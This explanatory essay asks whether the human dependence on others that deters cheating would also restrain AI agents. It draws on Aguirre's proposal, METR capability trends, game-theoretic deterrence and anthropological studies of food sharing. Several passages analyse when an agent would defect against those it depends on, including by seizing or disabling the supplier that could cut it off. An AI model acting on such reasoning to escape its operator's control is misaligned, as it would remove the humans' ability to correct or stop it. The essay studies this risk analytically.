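# How dependence on others restrains people, and whether it restrains AI agents

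## Why human interdependence matters to the debate about general AI agents

People depend on one another for food, work, shelter, protection and credit, and hardly anyone could provide all of these alone. Someone who cheats or harms others too often risks losing access to them. That risk is one reason billions of people, each with their own goals and able to learn almost any task, can live together without constant supervision.

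It is much less clear whether the same risk would restrain AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal, with little supervision of each step. It might write and test a program over several hours, or find a supplier, negotiate the price and place the order. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can instruct, change or stop it. Defection means gaining by breaking rules or by harming others who follow them, as when a seller takes the money and ships nothing. Dependence means needing something that another party controls. It is stronger when the need is greater and the thing is harder to get elsewhere.

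In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argued that governments should stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI. He writes that this combination is "currently unique to humans". But ordinary people have it, and societies let them sign contracts, start businesses and move to another city without asking permission. This raises the question of why an AI agent with the abilities of an ordinary person should be treated differently.

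### Three properties and a scale of ability

An AI system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily adapt it to do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks the system wasn't deliberately trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, qualifies. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, meets this standard, but only for that task. Aguirre thinks that people can, with effort, manage systems with one or two of these properties, and that the most acute danger comes from systems with all three.

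He also ranks general-purpose AI by ability. AGI in the table stands for artificial general intelligence.

| Type | Ability | Examples he gave in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive general-purpose AI | Average human level, sometimes higher | OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 |
| Expert-competitive general-purpose AI | Expert level at most tasks, with significant but limited autonomy | Possibly OpenAI's o3 with added tools, in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences |
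| Full AGI | Roughly all human intellectual tasks, at or beyond expert level, without help | None |
| Superintelligence | Far beyond people in every domain, even beyond experts pooling their skills | None |

An agent "below expert level" belongs in the top row. That row is unclear because the table puts human-competitive AI at the level of an average human, while the surrounding text puts it at the level of a typical professional, which is much higher for most professions. In the part of the proposal on legal liability, Aguirre calls a system "weak" if it falls roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.

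By these definitions, most people have only two of the three properties. An ordinary adult is strong in autonomy and generality but does not match experts across a broad range of tasks. The same is true of an AI agent of ordinary ability, and Aguirre does not propose to ban it. It would face lighter liability than full AGI. Its developer would have to register it with a national authority before training. Before release, the developer would also have to submit a safety case (a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level) and let independent auditors test the agent. Adults of similar ability face no such requirements, so the puzzle remains in a milder form, as a question about why the agent should.

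### The precedent argument

Aguirre himself raises the thought that human precedent might justify leniency. In a single paragraph he allows that there is a case for thinking human-competitive or even expert-competitive AI manageable, autonomy included, because the world already contains many very smart, self-directed people and they are "more-or-less manageable". A footnote adds that, hard as it is to align AI (to get it to do what people want), getting people to behave is harder still. In steps, the argument goes like this:

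1. Ordinary adults act on their own initiative, can take up almost any task, and think well enough to carry out long plans.
2. Societies let billions of them do so without prior approval, and the harm that results is tolerable.
3. An AI agent of ordinary ability would have autonomy, generality and intelligence to no greater degree than such an adult.
4. How much harm a free agent does depends on its degree of autonomy, generality and intelligence.
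5. So the harm from letting AI agents of ordinary ability act freely would be tolerable too.

Premise 2 is fairly safe, provided one remembers how many locks, police officers and courts "tolerable" already includes.

Premise 3 is harder to meet than it looks. Aguirre points out that people vary so much at any given task that there is no single human level, and that an AI system will be far above people at some things and well below them at others. He also lists advantages that an AI competitor would have at any level of skill. It would not tire, and its operator could run it faster by adding hardware or copy it along with everything it had learned. The copies could merge their skills and communicate at machine speed. Ten thousand copies of a mediocre AI bookkeeper, working all night at many times human speed, could do far more than one mediocre human bookkeeper. A defender of the argument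 could assume limits on speed and number as well as on skill, but would then have to explain what would impose those limits.

### Whether ability would stay ordinary

Aguirre's own answer to the precedent argument is that AI will not stay at roughly human level. Developers compete for profit and power, users are under pressure not to fall behind one another, and a sufficiently able system could design its own successor. He sees no barrier at the human level that would stop further improvement.

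Events since March 2025 mostly support Aguirre's view. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their ability by time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts an agent will complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. When Aguirre published, the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November 2026 and added much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the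 skilled people who tried them.

Models do less well at work that calls for judgement. Faisal recounts that METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none good enough. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. The method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

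Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark figures badly overstate what agents do in ordinary work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he estimates that models complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80 per cent reliability. Extrapolations from METR's chart at the same reliability are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. This gap is a reason not to picture today's agents as tireless all-round professionals, but an agent that beats trained programmers at optimising code and then bungles a colleague's vaguely worded request still has no close human equivalent.

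There is also evidence for the feedback loop that Aguirre feared. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues summarise the result in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) as progress at about twice the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. They now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. METR's estimate is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret what they saw.

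Whether or not 2027 is right, nobody should expect agents to stop at ordinary ability by themselves. Developers or governments would have to choose a limit at that level and enforce it. Aguirre proposes doing this mainly by limiting compute, the hardware and running time that AI systems need. He would cap training at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and running speed at 10²⁰ operations per second, and he thinks that hard global limits could hold AI's general ability at about the human level. He concedes that caps become less effective over time. One study he cites found that the computation needed to reach a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and if the most capable systems followed the same curve, a fixed limit would not be useful for long.

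The case of the ordinary agent is still worth settling. If governments did impose such a limit, industry would surely demand next that they let the permitted agents act freely, and the precedent argument is the natural way to justify that demand. More skilled agents also need less help from other people, so if the argument fails for ordinary agents, it will hardly succeed for brilliant ones.

### The reply from dependence

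Even if the limit holds and covers speed and numbers too, premise 4 is open to doubt, because autonomy, generality and intelligence are not the only things that determine how much harm a person does. People are tolerable partly because each of them needs many others. A swindler of average intelligence has to buy groceries, rent a flat, keep a bank account and find the next victim, and each of these involves someone who may hear about the swindle and refuse. When a swindler can expect to lose more from such refusals than the swindle would bring in, honesty is the better choice. Large crimes are harder still because they usually require accomplices. If AI agents do not need others in this way, the good behaviour of billions of humans is poor evidence of how AI agents will behave, however closely their abilities match.

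Aguirre answers the precedent argument only with the prediction that AI will outgrow human ability, not with this reply. In a few passages he comes close to the idea of dependence, but he doesn't use it as a reply. For example, he notes that an AI would not tire or have "other individual needs like humans", but he lists these as competitive advantages that would make it a cheap and relentless worker. He does not add that someone without needs has less to lose.

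The closest passage in Aguirre concerns people who use AI. He observes that a malicious person with enough money could already hire a team of chemists to make a new chemical weapon. In practice it is hard to get the money, assemble the team and persuade its members to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. AI that supplied the same skill with complete loyalty would remove that obstacle. Dependence restrains the person here just as the reply says it does, because the person needs chemists, who can refuse. But in this example AI frees a human being from depending on others. Aguirre also imagines a crime syndicate that uses AGI to blackmail thousands of people at once and to schedule its staff, and then wonders whether it would have any staff. In neither case does he apply the idea to an AI agent acting for itself.

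He offers a second, grim precedent. Humans last shared the planet with other minds that could speak, plan and build some 40,000 years ago in ice-age Europe, and those others, the Neanderthals, died out wholly or partly because of our ancestors. This encounter and the way people restrain one another within a society are both precedents of a sort, but humans and Neanderthals did not need each other, which is probably an important difference. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two cases differ in many other ways and nobody can rerun the encounter.

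Besides dependence on others, law and conscience restrain people. The state can penalize offenders who need nothing from their victims, and conscience can stop people from doing what they think is wrong even when nobody would find out.

Aguirre doubts that either liability or conscience would restrain an AI system directly. He writes that AI systems cannot be held responsible, and would therefore place liability on the people and organisations behind them. He also compares an advanced AI to a high-functioning psychopath, who knows what others consider right and can act accordingly when it is useful, without caring. If he is right on both counts, restraining AI agents has to rely more on dependence than restraining people does.

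The reply works only if two claims are true. The first is that dependence accounts for a good share of human restraint. If conscience accounts for nearly all of it, then dependence is not what makes the human precedent reassuring, and someone who distrusts AI agents should distrust them because they lack a conscience. The second claim is that AI agents depend on others less than people do, or in ways that restrain them less, and this is far from obvious. An agent runs on hardware that somebody owns and pays for, and its operator can stop it with a command, a kind of control that no employer has over an employee.

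## How dependence on others turns into restraint

An employer can dismiss a worker, a shopkeeper can turn away a customer, and an operator can shut down an AI agent. In each case, one party can withhold what the other needs to carry on. This power alone does not keep the other party honest. For example, a landlord could evict a tenant who cheats at cards, but will probably never hear about it and might not mind. Sociologists have explained where the power to withhold comes from, and game theorists have worked out when it is strong enough that a particular defection would, on average, leave the defector worse off.

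### Power as the other side of dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship rather than a person. A foreman, for example, may dominate the crew but defer to the plant manager. In his theory, A's dependence on B rises with A's investment in goals that B controls, and falls as those goals become easier to reach outside the relationship. These two parts match the need and scarcity already described. A goal can be anything from oil to encouragement. The difficulty of taking up an alternative also matters, so a job in another city is a poor substitute for someone who would have to move house.

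Emerson defines B's power over A as the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome. His central claim is that this power equals A's dependence on B, or in his words, that "power resides implicitly in the other's dependency". A depends on B more when A wants something B has and can't easily get it elsewhere. A baker has little power over customers who need bread but can walk to the next bakery, while a stamp dealer may have a great deal of power over a collector who wants a stamp that nobody else sells.

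Emerson gave only the direction of each effect and left the exact formula to experiment. Blau's *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964) came closer to a measurable quantity, proposing that dependence grows with the gap between what a supplier provides and the next-best option. A worker who earns 500 a week and could earn 450 elsewhere would lose only 50 a week if dismissed. If the employer uses this power to cut pay to 460, the gap shrinks to 10 and the employer loses most of that power.

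In this account, the supplier's demands don't have to be reasonable. Emerson remarks that someone who depends on another person for love and respect may follow that person into crimes they would normally resist. Dependence makes people do what their supplier wants, so it prevents harm to third parties only if the supplier objects to the harm.

### How unequal relationships shift

Emerson thought unequal relationships were unstable, because the stronger party tends to use its advantage and the weaker party looks for relief. The weaker party can change its own values so that obeying hurts less, as when a child comes to believe in its parents' rules. Emerson called this cost reduction, and it leaves the inequality in place. Relief can also come from a change in how much each party needs the other, which can happen in exactly four ways under his definition of dependence.

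He illustrated them with children. Two children, A and B, have only each other to play with, and they take turns choosing the game. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now has an alternative, B does not, and A begins to get its way more often. The balance can return in these ways:

- B loses interest in playing with others.
- B finds other playmates.
- A comes to value B's company more, typically because B offers admiration or deference, which costs B little.
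- B and C join forces and deal with A as one, which leaves A without an alternative.

Blau thought Emerson focused too much on how relationships recover and too little on how they become unequal. Blau listed four ways a person can avoid having to obey: offer something in return, go elsewhere, do without, or take the thing by force. Someone who can do none of these has to comply. Emerson's four don't include force, which matters here because a party strong enough to take what it needs doesn't depend on the owner's consent.

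Because people join forces, a person can lose the goodwill of people they never harmed. Emerson argued that group norms grow out of such coalitions. A norm is a demand that all members make of each member, and whoever breaks it faces the rest acting together. A university dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the other professors would support the dean, but they would side with the professor if the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car. Likewise, a grocer may refuse to serve a swindler who never cheated the grocer. Emerson also reported two experiments in which people conformed more when they cared more about the group, and less when other groups accepted them. He gave each result one line, without numbers, so they are evidence for the direction of the effects but little guide to their size.

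### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Emerson's theory identifies who can make demands on whom, but not whether the threat of refusal outweighs a particular temptation. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, addressed that question for agreements that no court enforces. If one party breaks the terms, the other can only end the agreement after finding out, so each party compares the gain from a violation with the future benefits it would lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, started from the same assumption about firms and cited some admittedly sketchy evidence that businesses punish broken deals mainly by withdrawing future business.

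The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives R = 3. If both defect, each receives P = 1. If only one defects, the defector receives T = 5 and the other receives S = 0. In a single round, a player receives more by defecting whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Repeating the game a known number of times does not change this outcome. *Repeated Games*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that both players will defect in the last period, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the period before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period.

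Suppose instead that nobody knows which period will be the last. Each player values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ lies between 0 and 1. A low δ may mean impatience, or a high chance that the relationship will end soon. Suppose also that each player follows a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until the other defects and then cutting off cooperation permanently.

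A player who always cooperates receives 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects receives T once and P in every later period. Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

For example, at δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7. Grim trigger is the harshest punishment available in this game, so milder threats will also fail at δ = 0.4.

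A δ above the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a player who expects the other to defect still does best by defecting. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled results from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played such games in the laboratory. The experimenters set δ by choosing the chance that the game would continue for another round. By the fifteenth game, 53 per cent of players cooperated in the first round when δ was high enough, compared with 17 per cent when it was too low.

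A stricter threshold allows for doubt about the other player. It is the δ above which cooperating is the better bet for someone who thinks the partner equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect every time. With the payoffs above, this raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.6. In games that met the stricter threshold, 63 per cent cooperated, compared with 20 per cent in games that did not. So a valuable future changes behaviour a great deal, but over a third of practised players still defected at the outset even when both thresholds favoured cooperation.

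### The deterrence condition

Two quantities from the game also apply to ordinary life. The first is the one-time gain from defecting, G = T − R. The second is the value of the relationship per period, compared with having lost it, v = R − P. Cooperation holds when G is at most δv/(1 − δ), the discounted value of the relationship over all future periods.

This assumes that the partner always finds out and always leaves, and that the defector can find nothing comparable elsewhere. Both assumptions are easy to relax. Let p be the chance that others catch the defector and cut them off, and let s be the share of v that the defector could replace from another source. After a cut-off the defector loses only (1 − s)v per period, and the loss comes only with probability p. Defection does not pay when

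p(1 − s)·δv/(1 − δ) > G

When p = 1 and s = 0, the inequality reduces to the one for the original game, where G and v both equal 2. The left side is then larger than the right when δ is above 0.5, and the two choices are equally good when δ is exactly 0.5. When the inequality holds, dependence restrains the player. The same condition applies to someone who plans to defect in every period. They face the same gamble each time for as long as the relationship survives, so if defecting once is a bad bet, defecting repeatedly is too.

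*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) explains why wages do not fall until everyone has a job. In its model, employers cannot watch workers all the time, so they catch only some shirkers. If dismissed workers could find equally good jobs at once, they would lose nothing by being dismissed, and everyone would shirk. To give its workers something to lose, each firm tries to pay more than the going wage. When all firms do this, they hire fewer people, and the threat of unemployment deters shirking instead. The wage needed to prevent shirking is higher when shirkers are less likely to be caught or when new jobs are quicker to find.

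Their model also assumes that dismissal carries no stigma, because all workers are alike and the next employer has no reason to think worse of someone who was dismissed. Where dismissal does damage a worker's reputation, s is lower and the threat of losing the job is stronger.

Some invented figures show how much p and s matter. Suppose a relationship is worth v = 10 per period and δ = 0.95. Its future is then worth 0.95 × 10/0.05 = 190. Compare a villager whom everybody knows with an anonymous actor in a large market, and give each of them either few or many alternatives:

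| Actor | p | s | Largest gain the threat deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known villager, few alternatives | 0.8 | 0.25 | 114 |
| Known villager, many alternatives | 0.8 | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Anonymous actor, few alternatives | 0.2 | 0.25 | 28.5 |
| Anonymous actor, many alternatives | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.8 |

All four get the same benefit from the relationship, but the known villager with few alternatives would forgo a gain thirty times as large as the anonymous actor with many alternatives would. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such values for a real village or market. Because the terms multiply, the threat deters nothing when p is zero or s is one, however great the need. Patience also matters. If δ falls to 0.5, the future is worth only 10, and the threat deters the same villager only from gains up to 6.

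Even if detection were certain and the swindler had no alternatives, the threat of losing the relationship would not deter a swindle that gained more than 190. Raising that limit requires a larger v, which group norms provide. If the grocer, the landlord and the bank would all hear about a swindle and refuse to deal with the swindler, v covers those relationships as well as the one with the victim.

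### Where dependence fails to bind

An actor may need something badly and still have no reason to behave. This can happen in several ways:

- The supplier cannot tell who defected. Attribution, the tracing of an act to whoever did it, fails and p falls. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, describes the problem of cheap pseudonyms, where a seller with a bad record on a trading site closes the account and returns under a new name. Communities can respond by giving every newcomer worse terms for a while, so that a fresh name costs something.
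- The supplier cannot refuse. A contract or a threat may bind it, or it may have no other customer. Kirk (2025) models a party that takes more than is sustainable from another that cannot leave. The trapped party can still adjust its effort, so it can often refuse in part.
- The supplier does not want to refuse. Turning a customer away costs a sale, and some suppliers profit from the misconduct, as a dealer in stolen goods does. Others fear reprisals. Buyers on eBay had reason to hesitate before giving a bad rating while sellers could rate them in return.
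- The actor can steal the thing. Refusal then changes little, because theft is another source and s is close to one.
- Another willing supplier exists. Wolitzky shows that if partners can part at any time and start again with strangers who know nothing of their past, cooperation from the first day of every relationship cannot last, since a cheat could exploit a new partner in each period. It can survive if new partners hold back at first, so that leaving an old one means going through the wait again.
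- The actor does not value the future. A desperate or impatient person has a low δ, and so does anyone about to leave. Shapiro and Stiglitz note that a worker who will have to leave the firm anyway might as well cheat it. Whether AI agents value the future at all is a question of its own.

Several of these problems can occur together in a mild form. To cut off a defector, the supplier must notice the defection, trace it to the right party, and be both able and willing to refuse. If each of these steps succeeds four times in five, the probability of a cut-off, p, is only about 0.41, so more than half of all defectors would carry on.

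### Control and bargaining

The discussion so far has covered only one party's decision about whether to defect. In most relationships, each side needs something from the other, and the side that needs the other less can set the terms.

Suppose A provides B with something worth 10 per period more than B's next-best option, while A could get whatever B provides just as easily elsewhere. A loses nothing by leaving, so A can credibly threaten to leave unless B makes concessions worth almost 10 in every period. B has no similar threat to make, so B can only comply or do without what A provides.

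If B also provides A with something worth 10, ending the relationship hurts both equally. Either can refuse the other's demands, so they have to bargain. Most cases lie between this and one-sided dependence. If B provides A with something worth 4, they still bargain, but A has less to lose from a breakdown and can expect better terms.

Blau held that when two sides influence each other equally, neither has power. Emerson disagreed, because each may still have a profound hold over the other. He distinguished power advantage, the difference between the two sides' dependence on each other, from cohesion, the average of the two. His version is more useful for explaining restraint. Two partners who built a firm together and could not run it separately will each put up with a lot before cheating the other. Two acquaintances who could easily do without each other are just as equal but far less restrained.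 When dependence is one-sided, it restrains only the dependent party.

The same reasoning applies to states. *International Power* (2025) models trade between countries and identifies unequal dependence on imports as a source of coercive power. Its measure gives more weight to goods that are hard to replace, which fits Emerson's point about alternatives.

Even when two groups depend on each other, the individuals in them may have no bargaining power. Blau observed that a large employer depends on its workforce but hardly on any one worker, because it can plan for turnover. One worker's threat to leave therefore achieves little. Workers can make the employer negotiate by threatening to leave together, but only if they can organise and keep to their agreement.

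### What the condition leaves out

The deterrence condition counts only the loss of a relationship. Law adds an expected penalty, which belongs on the left side of the inequality. But law also relies partly on dependence, because judges and police need a reason to do their jobs. Wolitzky describes a model he built with the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which enforcers punish offenders partly because everybody else would stop cooperating if the enforcers did not.

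Conscience makes the gain from cheating less attractive, so people cheat less than the condition predicts. Conscience may also come partly from dependence. Emerson counted a child's adoption of its parents' rules as cost reduction, and someone who adopts a rule this way may follow it long after the need that led to it has gone. The condition gives no reason to expect the same of an actor that only calculates.

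A small rate of mistaken punishment can greatly weaken the threat. In the villager's case, the chance of a cut-off after a real offence is p = 0.8. If the neighbours also shun an honest person by mistake in 5 per cent of periods, the largest gain that the threat deters drops from 114 to about 55. This is because honesty now gives less protection against a cut-off, and the relationship it preserves will probably not last as long. More forgiving punishments limit the damage from mistakes but also deter less. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, punishes one defection with one defection. With the payoffs used above, it needs a δ of at least 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a permanent cut-off.

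The condition also assumes that the supplier will still be able to refuse. A defector who kills, bankrupts or takes over the supplier no longer faces that refusal, so the threat may disappear when the possible gain is greatest. Whether the defector benefits depends on what is left afterwards. In Kirk's model, failure is irreversible and wipes out all future value, so a rational party with a safer option will not risk it. A farmer who burns down the only mill in the district has nowhere to grind grain, but one who seizes the mill and knows how to run it still gets flour without paying the miller. The miller is therefore safe only while nobody else can do the work.

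## How dependence restrains people, and where it fails

Most people rely on others for work they cannot do themselves, as a farmer relies on a miller. How much this restrains them depends on what they need, who supplies it, and how the supplier responds to bad conduct. Food is the easiest need to study, because anthropologists living in small communities that hunt, gather and garden have weighed portions and recorded who gave what to whom.

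### Food, and care during illness

In the 1980s the Hiwi of Venezuela lived almost entirely on wild foods, and a Hiwi hunter came home with nothing from about 65 per cent of his hunts. At that rate, a hunter would fail three times in a row more than a quarter of the time. If five hunters share what they catch and their luck is independent, all five fail on only about one day in nine. Sharing makes the supply of meat steadier, but each hunter's meals then depend on the others' willingness to keep sharing.

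How much meat a Hiwi family gave another depended partly on how much it received. *Reciprocal altruism and food sharing decisions among Hiwi and Ache hunter–gatherers* (Gurven, 2004) compared what each pair of families gave each other, using records of 141 sharing events among 37 families. The analysis allowed for kinship and the distance between houses, so that favours to relatives and neighbours would not look like exchange. For every kilogram of meat that one family gave another, about 0.69 kilograms came back, as Gurven reported in *The Evolution of Contingent Cooperation* (2006). For fruit, roots and similar foods the figure was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Anyone could gather these foods, and everyone did so in the same season, so families didn't need to get them from neighbours. Families therefore returned food mainly when they depended on each other for it. The sample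 leaned towards houses near the anthropologists, so the contrast between meat and gathered foods is more reliable than the exact figures.

People did not keep strict accounts, and families that produced little received more than they gave. Gurven adds that people usually gossiped about someone, withheld shares, changed partners or ostracized them only after several clear failures to share. In the deterrence condition, p is low for a single failure and much higher for repeated failures.

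People need others most when they cannot work. Ache adults in eastern Paraguay were ill on about 6.5 per cent of days during one three-month study. *Productivity loss associated with functional disability in a contemporary small-scale subsistence population* reports that more than 60 per cent of people among the Shiwiar of Ecuador have had a fracture, infection, bite or other impairment that interfered with their work for at least a month. A person living alone would have to get through that time on whatever was within reach.

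Gurven, Allen-Arave and colleagues (2000), in *It's a Wonderful Life*, tested whether past generosity brings help at such times. In 1998 they recorded 380 food distributions on an Ache reservation with 117 permanent residents. They also asked 50 adults about the last time they had been hurt badly enough to stay in bed. Thirty-nine described a recent episode, typically lasting three or four days, when they received an average of 3.3 items of food from 2.4 people. Those who normally gave away more than the median share of what they produced got more food, from more people, than those who gave away less.

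The share people gave away seems to have mattered more than the amount. Productive people who kept a larger part for themselves gave away about 43 kilograms each during the study, while less productive but generous people gave about 10. The generous group still received more help when they fell ill. But the productive, less generous group had only three people, and each patient recalled a single episode of illness. Two of the generous patients had been ill for much longer than a few days, one for two months and the other for four years, and leaving them out shrinks the difference without removing it. The researchers also could not rule out that people who expected to fall ill gave more beforehand. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

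If the effect is real, the benefit of a good reputation arrives rarely and all at once, like an insurance payment. A stingy hunter may not notice any loss for years, so the prospect of help in illness restrains only people who give some weight to distant misfortunes (those with a high δ).

### Standing in the group

Before neighbours withhold food, they usually complain. Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, took notes on 308 conversations among these Kalahari foragers, about half in 1974 and half in 1996–97. Of these conversations, 171 included criticism of someone and only 22 included praise. The offender was present or within earshot in 69 per cent of the cases of criticism. Anyone who made a harsh complaint was unlikely to share food with the offender until the anger passed.

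Wiessner stayed long enough to see what followed:

| Outcome of the criticism | Cases |
|---|---|
| Offender heard it and did not visibly respond | 66 |
| Others rallied against the offender | 44 |
| Offender made amends or considered it | 22 |
| Others told the critic to stop | 12 |
| Offender argued back | 8 |
| Someone left for days, weeks or months | 7 |
| Others refused to share or to deal with the offender | 5 |
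| Violence | 5 |
| Ostracism | 2 |

The group clearly cut someone off in only seven of 171 cases. Part of the reason may be that the threat was enough, since some offenders did give way. One cattle owner sat silently through repeated accusations that he did not share his meat, then remarked that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and shared the meat. But the threat can't be the full explanation, because Wiessner estimates that only about a third of the complaints that met with silence changed anything.

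The other reason is that the group needed the offender too. In a sparse population, a camp that drives out a hunter or a grandmother may not find a replacement. When a group criticised someone, everyone present joined in only a third of the cases, and some people held back so that the offender would have enough friends to stay. In one village, younger residents spent months trying to depose an ageing leader who hoarded tea and sugar. Whenever his reputation was about to sink further, he killed a large animal and shared it out, or performed brilliantly for tourists, and he was still leader when he died. Groups were even more lenient towards lazy people. Only five cases concerned low effort, though every camp had able people who did far less than others. Their neighbours seldom scolded them but thought less of them, and they had fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners.

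Events after the 1970s offer a rough test of the idea that alternatives weaken restraint. When the government began to deliver food rations and old-age pensions, people complained less about relatives who neglected them, because they had another source of support. Between 1993 and 2003 homicide rose enormously, and offenders faced few consequences. Wiessner attributes this mainly to rapid change and alcohol, and thinks that the people who used to punish offenders now had too much to lose by doing so. Refusing someone always means giving something up. To keep enforcers working, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model relies on punishing those who fail to punish, but Wiessner never saw anyone do this to a neighbour in her years of fieldwork.

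### Trade at a distance

A merchant cannot watch an agent across the sea the way camp members can watch one another. In the eleventh century, the Maghribis, Jewish traders from the western Muslim lands, did business throughout the Mediterranean. A merchant in Old Cairo might send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could sell them, report a lower price and pocket the difference.

The economist Avner Greif proposed an answer in his 1989 article *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* and modeled it as a game in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993). In his account, the Maghribis formed a coalition whose members employed only one another and never hired an agent who had cheated a fellow member. If the cheat later traded as a merchant, his own agents could cheat him without damaging their reputations. This last rule mattered because the same trader could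 be the merchant in one deal and the agent in the next. Reason's *Trading on Reputation* describes a quarrel between two traders, Sumhun and Joseph, who could each take either role.

Greif also had to explain why a merchant who had not been cheated would join the boycott. An agent with a clean record has future jobs to lose, so modest pay is enough to keep him honest. A known cheat can expect few future jobs, so he would need higher pay to stay honest, by the same reasoning Shapiro and Stiglitz applied to wages. Honest agents are therefore cheaper to hire, and each merchant shuns the cheat out of self-interest, without anyone having to organise the boycott.

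Most of the evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom where people put discarded writings that might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil's collection of traders' letters and papers from it has 818 items. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reexamined these documents and concluded that the coalition never existed. The Maghribis took disputes to Jewish courts and Muslim judges, and the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. They also formed legal partnerships and did business with outsiders. In Edwards and Ogilvie's reading, none of Greif's examples shows the group acting together against a cheat. Greif replied in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders: Refuting Edwards and Ogilvie*.

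The dispute matters outside medieval history because the World Bank opened its *World Development Report 2002* with the coalition. For deterrence, the main question is how many relationships a cheat stood to lose. In the published version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements, so a cheat probably did risk losing his regular partners. It is much less certain that every Maghribi from Spain to Egypt would have shut him out, and the courts clearly did some of the enforcement that Greif attributed to reputation.

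### A stake in other people's survival

The threat of losing meat, being criticised or losing a contract works only if someone notices the offence and responds. The biologist Gilbert Roberts described a different effect in *Cooperation through Interdependence* (2005). If A does better when B is alive and well, A has a stake in B. A then gains by helping B whenever the stake multiplied by the benefit to B is greater than what A gives up, even if B never returns the favour or finds out who helped. A hunter who can bring down large game only with a partner has reason to feed the partner through an illness. Roberts modelled the rule on W. D. Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with the stake in place of genetic relatedness.

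The same arithmetic applies to harm. If A's stake in B is 0.3, an act that makes B lose 100 also makes A lose 30, even if no one catches A. A therefore gains only if the act brings in more than 30. But the stake restrains A only from harm that makes B less useful to A. A slave owner's stake in the slaves' ability to work, for example, gives him no reason to free them.

*Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) traces human morality to people's dependence on one another. First, early humans came to depend on foraging together, so they cared how their partners fared and had to be partners others would choose. Later, as groups grew and competed, this concern spread from particular partners to the whole group, and groups developed shared customs, norms and institutions. On this view, dependence made cheating harmful to the cheater and also led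 people to care about fairness, including people who currently have nothing to lose.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from comparing people with other primates. According to *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, children dislike getting more than their share as well as getting less, while other primates show signs of minding only when they get less. Three-year-olds also divide a reward more equally when they have worked together for it, but chimpanzees do not. These findings fit the hypothesis, but they also fit others, and nobody can observe the foraging groups in which the change is supposed to have happened.

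### Depending on strangers

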